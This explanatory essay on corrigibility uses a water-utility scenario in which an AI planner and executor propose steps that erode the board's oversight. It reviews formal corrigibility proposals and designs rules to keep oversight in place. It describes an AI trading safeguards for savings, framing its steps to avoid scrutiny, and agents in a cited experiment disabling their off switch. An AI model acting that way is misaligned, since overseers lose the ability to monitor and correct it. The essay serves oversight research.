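A high score doesn't mean that the board can prevent harm. If the executor also let the board choose among 1,024 layouts for the weekly report, the score would rise by 10 bits without helping anyone stop a bad dose. A choice among eight dangerous timetables would also score highly. The score doesn't account for the downsides of each change, and it is a poor guide to information capture. After step 6, the board could have all 3 bits and not know that it should use them.

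Turner offered this as one way to quantify part of corrigibility and warned that a capable AI could not safely optimise it. An agent rewarded for a high score might offer people endless control over situations that never arise. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes training language models partly with a formal measure of corrigibility, but it is a research agenda and reports no results.

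### Nayebi's five ranked utilities

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) ranks oversight above the agent's task instead of assigning a penalty to lost oversight. In each round of his model, the agent can act at once, shut itself down, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the agent off. The agent's reward combines five separate utilities.

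| Rank | Utility | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself down |
| 2 | Switch access | A penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 if any is false |
| 4 | Caution | A penalty for changing a list of auxiliary measures, as in AUP |
| 5 | Task | Ordinary reward, between −*B* and *B* |

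The agent multiplies each utility by a weight and adds the results. The weights, *α*<sub>1</sub> to *α*<sub>5</sub>, fall from the top rank to the bottom, and must also satisfy

*α*<sub>1</sub> > *α*<sub>3</sub> + ½*α*<sub>4</sub> + *Bα*<sub>5</sub>,

*α*<sub>3</sub> > ½*α*<sub>4</sub> + *Bα*<sub>5</sub>,

*α*<sub>4</sub> > (2*B*/|*c*|)*α*<sub>5</sub>,

where *c* is the smallest caution penalty the agent can incur. If *B* is 1 and *c* is −0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 will do. The agent can then gain at most 2 from its task, by going from −1 to 1, while even the smallest caution penalty costs it 0.1 × 21 = 2.1. No saving, however large, can pay for it. Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the off switch alone, tells the truth and avoids the caution penalty.

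This would prevent the planner from trading safeguards for money, but it wouldn't necessarily stop step 5. An executor that proposes to retire the crews and waits for the board's answer gets the highest score for deference, its off switch still works, and everything it has told the board is true. Only the caution utility can count against the step, and only if the designers included "a crew can shut any valve by hand" in the list of auxiliary measures. In a revised version published in February 2026, Nayebi adds that an agent proposing a flawed sensor would incur a caution penalty, but that also requires the list to include a measure that the flaw would affect.

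Nayebi distinguishes an agent that accepts correction from one that benefits people. In his example, an overseer approves every action, though each is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1, so a perfectly obedient agent leaves the overseer worse off. To rule this out, he assumes that people are vigilant, meaning that they switch the agent off whenever their information, correctly interpreted, implies that its action is worse than shutting down. The condition comes from Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023), which defines a related form of corrigibility and shows that it protects people from harm. Step 6 makes the condition much harder to meet, because the board would have to work out what the weekly report leaves out.

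For longer runs, Nayebi adds a control meter, *L*, which goes from 0 when people have full control to 1 when they have none:

*L*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = min(1, *L*<sub>*t*</sub> + drift + noise).

The drift is the risk to control that the designer assigned to the action. An action is permitted only if it raises the expected reading no more than doing nothing would. Any agent that the original agent creates must permanently obey the same rules, and it inherits the five utilities. If the executor's twelve sub-agents had all inherited these utilities, each would accept an order to stop, but the board would still have to get the order to each of them.

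*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also extends corrigibility to new agents, but does so by changing an agent's goal so that the agent expects the same reward whether or not it accepts an update. A later version reports that such goals produced the intended behaviour in simple grid worlds and in language models that received them as prompts. However, rules for successors don't cover everything an executor might install. For example, an alarm filter can hide an alarm even though it has no goals to inherit.

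The designer supplies every drift in the control meter in advance, so the meter doesn't measure anything, though a real measurement would be very useful to the water board. If the designer thinks step 4 is harmless and gives it a drift of zero, the meter's reading will not change when the board loses its separate logs. The drift also depends only on the action. Switching the executor's chlorine monitor to hourly averages gets the same figure whether the laboratory has its own monitor or the board has already retired it. Nayebi says in the 2026 version that the meter is only a mathematical device for a proof.

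### What the guarantees amount to

Agents learn their utilities imperfectly, so Nayebi also bounds the chance that an agent ever acts without approval, lies or incurs a caution penalty. Over *T* rounds, the chance is at most

*ε* × *C* × (1 + 1/*γ* + 1/*γ*<sup>2</sup> + … + 1/*γ*<sup>*T*−1</sup>).

Here *ε* combines errors in the learned utilities and in planning, *C* gets smaller as the gaps between the weights widen, and *γ* is the discount on later rewards. The sum in brackets depends only on the discount and the number of rounds. At a discount of 0.99, it grows like this:

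| Rounds | Sum in brackets | Largest *ε* × *C* that keeps the bound at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5 | 0.00096 |
| 100 | 171 | 0.000058 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 million | 0.0000000044 |

A ten-step plan looks manageable, but a thousand rounds would require almost perfect learning. *ε* already includes the error in the learned utilities multiplied by 4/(1 − *γ*), which is 400 when *γ* = 0.99.

Even the first row needs an extra assumption. The proof requires margins, calculated from the weights, that are more than 198 times the limit on the agent's reward in one round. The weights alone can't produce a margin of even twice that limit. For discounts of one-half or more, Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards to limit how much later rounds can matter. Without clipping, all the conditions can hold together only at discounts below one-third, where the sum for ten rounds is more than 29,000. Such a loose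 upper bound gives the board little reassurance, though it doesn't show that failure is likely.

The bound on loss of control is weaker still. If none of the other failures occurs, the chance that the meter ever passes a level *m* is at most

e<sup>−*m*²/(2*T*)</sup>.

The meter can't exceed 1, so for 100 rounds this bound is never below e<sup>−1/200</sup>, or about 0.995. At best, the board would learn that its chance of losing control is no more than 99.5%.

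The assumptions are also a problem. The meter starts at 0, cannot go below 0 and, under the rule for permitted actions, is never expected to rise, so it must stay at 0. The result therefore applies only to an agent whose actions never reduce control, but the board wants to know which actions do reduce it.

### Checking a limited number of steps

Somebody might also tamper with an agent so that it loses the five utilities. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. The proof, which resembles the one about access control, uses an agent that runs a computer program and breaks the rules only if the program finishes. Here too, it may still be possible to prove that a particular agent is safe.

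The problem becomes decidable if the verifier looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. In Nayebi's method, the verifier runs the agent many times in a simulation, stops each run at the chosen horizon and estimates how often the agent breaks a rule. For the water plan, that would require a simulation of the pipes, the executor and the board's decisions. The horizon also has to be long enough. A verifier that checks for bad doses of disinfectant only three steps beyond step 4 stops at step 7 and finds nothing.

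The test in Nayebi's proof is more lenient than his definition of safety. By his definition, an agent is safe only if it has no chance of breaking a rule within the horizon, but the verifier passes any agent whose estimated failure rate is below one in four. An agent that broke the rules in 10% of runs would usually pass. A board would need about 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 1%.

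### Why doing nothing is a poor baseline

AUP and Nayebi's design both compare an action with doing nothing, which can reward neglect. Suppose the laboratory's chlorine gauges send their readings to the board over a secure connection whose digital certificate expires on 1 June. The executor can renew the certificate in five minutes. If it does nothing, the gauges keep measuring but the board stops receiving the readings.

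Give the board a score of 1 if the readings arrive and 0 if they don't, and penalise any difference from the baseline.

| Baseline | Score in the baseline | Penalty for renewing | Penalty for letting it expire |
|---|---|---|---|
| The situation today | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| What happens if the executor does nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The level the board requires | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If doing nothing is the baseline, the executor is penalised for keeping the board informed but not for letting its readings stop. Nayebi's 2025 version assumes that the world stays the same when the agent does nothing, so the caution penalty favours renewal, but only because certificates in that model don't expire on their own. His 2026 version lets the world change while the agent is inactive, which is more realistic but gives the wrong answer here.

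Comparing everything with the starting situation causes other problems. If the laboratory decides to retire a broken gauge, the executor would be penalised for the change unless it stopped the laboratory from making it. Comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted can also encourage odd behaviour. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* gives the example of an agent that rescues a vase, collects its reward and then destroys the vase, because the vase would have broken without the agent. The paper therefore compares acting with not acting at each step, starting from the current situation. This removes the reason to destroy the vase, but it also leaves out earlier losses. Once the crews have gone, doing nothing at step 8 also means having no crews, so step 8 gets no penalty for running without them.

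Designers could penalise only decreases, so that renewing the certificate would carry no penalty. But in an experiment in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), agents with this kind of penalty disabled their off switch, while agents penalised for any change did not. The baseline was again inaction. A likely explanation is that an agent can achieve more if it stays on, so disabling the switch counted as an increase, which this penalty ignores.

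The board can avoid that result by scoring what people can do instead of what the agent can do, so that a disabled switch counts as a loss. It can set a required level for each ability and penalise only shortfalls. The executor would then have to keep the certificate valid, but the laboratory could still add better gauges without penalty. This is close to the earlier rule that no step may shrink what the board protects, and like that rule, it covers only what somebody remembered to list.

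### Time-limited bypasses

The board can treat some steps with extra care even without a reliable score. Chemical plants and refineries face a similar decision whenever engineers need to test or repair a safety device while the plant is running. They have to bypass the device, which may be a sensor and valve that shut off a reactor when the pressure gets too high.

The international standard IEC 61511 covers such systems. According to clauses quoted in a Schneider Electric manual, a plant may keep running with a device in bypass only if a hazards analysis has found that other measures, called compensating measures, are in place and reduce the risk enough. Operators must know what to do before and during the bypass, and how long it may last. A compensating measure might be an extra operator who watches the pressure and can shut the reactor down by hand.

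Bridges (2022), in *Using Time-at-Risk to Set Maximum Time That an IPL Can Be Bypassed*, bases the time limit on how much a bypass adds to the chance that a protection fails when needed (an IPL is an independent protection layer). In a simple version of the calculation, suppose a shutdown valve fails on 1% of the occasions when the plant needs it. If engineers bypass it for 3.65 days a year, or 1% of the time, the average chance of failure becomes

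0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0199,

which is almost double. A whole month would bring it to about 9%. Seen this way, step 5 is a bypass with no end date and no compensating measure.

Time limits are hard to keep. In *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management*, Deshpande, a safety engineer at a petrochemical company, blames this on a lack of readily available safety information, operators who are unaware of the issue, and a culture that puts production first. The water board should expect similar pressure, because a trial that saves money every month will have defenders when it comes up for renewal.

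### Five rules for approving a loss of oversight

*Someone unaffected by the step must also approve it.* The board can't be the only judge of step 6, because step 6 determines what the board will know when it later reviews the decision. The city council's auditor could be the second approver, as long as the auditor keeps getting laboratory results and complaints directly.

*The old and new monitoring systems must run together before the old one stops.* This trial should include planned faults. The board should also find out who can alter each channel, since matching readings won't show that.

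*Permission to go without a safeguard must expire.* The old safeguard should return unless somebody renews the permission to do without it. The laboratory's certificate works the other way, because the monitoring ends if everybody forgets about it. Expiry only works while the old safeguard still exists. If the crews have found other jobs, nobody will come back to work the valves when the permission expires.

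*Later steps that relied on the old safeguard need fresh approval.* If the board has already approved step 8 in principle, it probably assumed that the laboratory's gauges would catch a bad dose. It should reconsider step 8 before step 4 takes effect, while it still has independent readings. Under a related rule in European law, high-risk AI systems need a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that such a modification is hard to tell from changes the provider anticipated. It concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the AI Act's requirements.

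*Some time must pass between the decision and its effect.* Sweden's parliament normally has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, in the same words, with a general election between the votes. The election gives voters a chance to replace the people who will cast the second vote. Poland's law of December 2015 on the Constitutional Tribunal, by contrast, took effect at once. Because it was an ordinary law, a procedure like Sweden's would have delayed it only if the rules it changed had been in the constitution.

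The delay before the water board's second vote has to bring new information or new people to judge it. A second vote a week later by the same people with the same report would add very little. The board could vote again after the auditor has published the trial results, or after the council has appointed new members. It can also exempt urgent repairs, as long as each exemption has a compensating measure and ends within days.

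### The rules applied to steps 4 to 6

The planner wrote steps 4, 5 and 6 as permanent changes that the board could approve at a single meeting. Under the five rules, they might look like this:

| | Step 4: merge the logs | Step 5: retire the crews | Step 6: rely on the weekly report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional approver | Council's auditor, advised by an engineer from another utility | Council's auditor and the fire service | Council's auditor |
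| Trial | Dashboard and separate logs run together for a year | Skeleton crew runs one district by hand every month | Board compares the report with original complaints and laboratory results |
| If nobody renews the permission | Separate logs remain the official record | Full crews return after six months | Board goes back to reading all its sources |
| Steps to reconsider first | 8 and 9 | 8, 9 and 10 | 7 to 10 |
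| Time before the final vote | One year | Six months, including a dry summer | Until the council has appointed new members |

The trials may show that some of the original savings are safe. For example, the board might find it can read a random sample of complaints instead of all of them. Step 5 is the hardest to test, because the full crews have to stay available while the skeleton crew does the work. The city could lend the other workers to repair projects for six months, which would save less than retiring them but would let them return.

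Suppose the trials lead the board to keep the laboratory's logs and the independent reports, but replace the full crews with a skeleton crew. The logs and reports together cost $300,000 over the life of the plan. If a skeleton crew costs the same share of the full crews' $700,000 as it did in the earlier comparison, it adds about $156,000. The city then spends about $456,000 on oversight and still saves about $544,000 of the planner's $1 million.

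That spending is worthwhile if it keeps the board's catch rate at 90% instead of 30% and the chance of a $50 million fault is above about 1.5%. At a lower chance, the planner would be right that the safeguards cost more than they save. The calculation leaves out the cost of the trials and the benefits the city loses while waiting. Delaying step 4 by a year also means maintaining two systems for another year, and going without a better dashboard for that year if the board forbids its use. The board should let people use the dashboard during the trial and delay only the removal of the logs.

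### Misclassified steps and tired reviewers

Applying the five rules to every leak repair would take too long, so somebody has to decide which steps they apply to. The planner shouldn't make that decision alone. Boeing's staff planned to describe MCAS in a way that would attract less scrutiny, and a planner trained to win approval could learn to describe its own steps that way. It would help to check whether a step removes a source of information, changes who can edit one, reduces the number of people who could take over, or alters the rules of review.

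Even good questions will produce mistakes. Suppose the planner proposes 100 steps a year, five of which weaken oversight. The questions flag four of those five and 19 harmless steps, so the board holds 23 special reviews. If it has 115 hours for them, it can spend five hours on each.

The board might prefer to review all 100 steps this way, in case the questions miss some. It would then have just over an hour for each. If the board recognises 90% of the steps that weaken oversight in five-hour reviews and 60% in one-hour reviews, it would catch an average of 3.6 of the five with the questions and 3 without them. Either approach could prove better with the true figures, but reviewing more steps doesn't necessarily mean more oversight. The board might also tire of the one-hour reviews over the year and do them less well.

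An approval rule can therefore weaken oversight by using up the reviewers' attention. The board could check for this by adding a few old proposals with known faults to the queue and counting how many it catches. Someone other than the executor should choose these proposals. If the board starts missing more of them, it can raise the threshold for special review, hire help or ask the planner for fewer steps.

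Misclassification is most dangerous for steps that look like improvements. None of the questions would flag the executor's new chlorine monitor. The later proposal to retire the laboratory's monitor removes a source, so the questions would flag it unless someone has relabelled it as routine maintenance. They would probably miss the switch to hourly averages, because it removes nothing from the list of sources.

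### Who reviews the reviewer

Adding an approver solves only part of the problem. The council's auditor could also come to depend on the executor's weekly report, or could know so little about water treatment that the executor has to explain every figure. The people least affected by a step often know the least about it, so the table pairs the auditor with an engineer from another utility, though even that engineer might work for a city that uses the same executor.

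Several parties can check one another in a loop, which avoids an endless chain of reviewers, each appointed to check the last. The laboratory checks the executor's readings, the auditor checks that the laboratory calibrates its gauges, the council appoints the auditor, and residents elect the council. The rule to protect is that nobody may change the evidence used to judge their own work, or the people who judge it, without someone else's consent. A loop is slower than a single chain of command, and a disagreement between two of its members can delay a useful repair.

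The approval rules also have to apply to changes to the rules themselves. Otherwise the board could abolish the waiting period at one meeting and approve step 6 at the next. Sweden's rule of two votes is itself part of the constitution, so changing it also takes two votes.

None of this helps much if one group gains influence over every member of the loop. Poland's parliament, president and Constitutional Tribunal were separate institutions, but after 2015 politicians and judges from the same side held enough positions in all three that they did little to check one another. A city could have the same problem without any political plan if the laboratory, the auditor and the council all started using software from the firm that sells the executor.

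Residents can provide a last check from outside the system. If the laboratory publishes its raw readings and the city pays for anyone to have their tap water tested elsewhere, a resident who finds almost no chlorine can show the result to a newspaper. This check would be unlikely to catch a brief fault in the middle of the night, but the executor doesn't control which taps people test, and the board can't remove the residents to save money.
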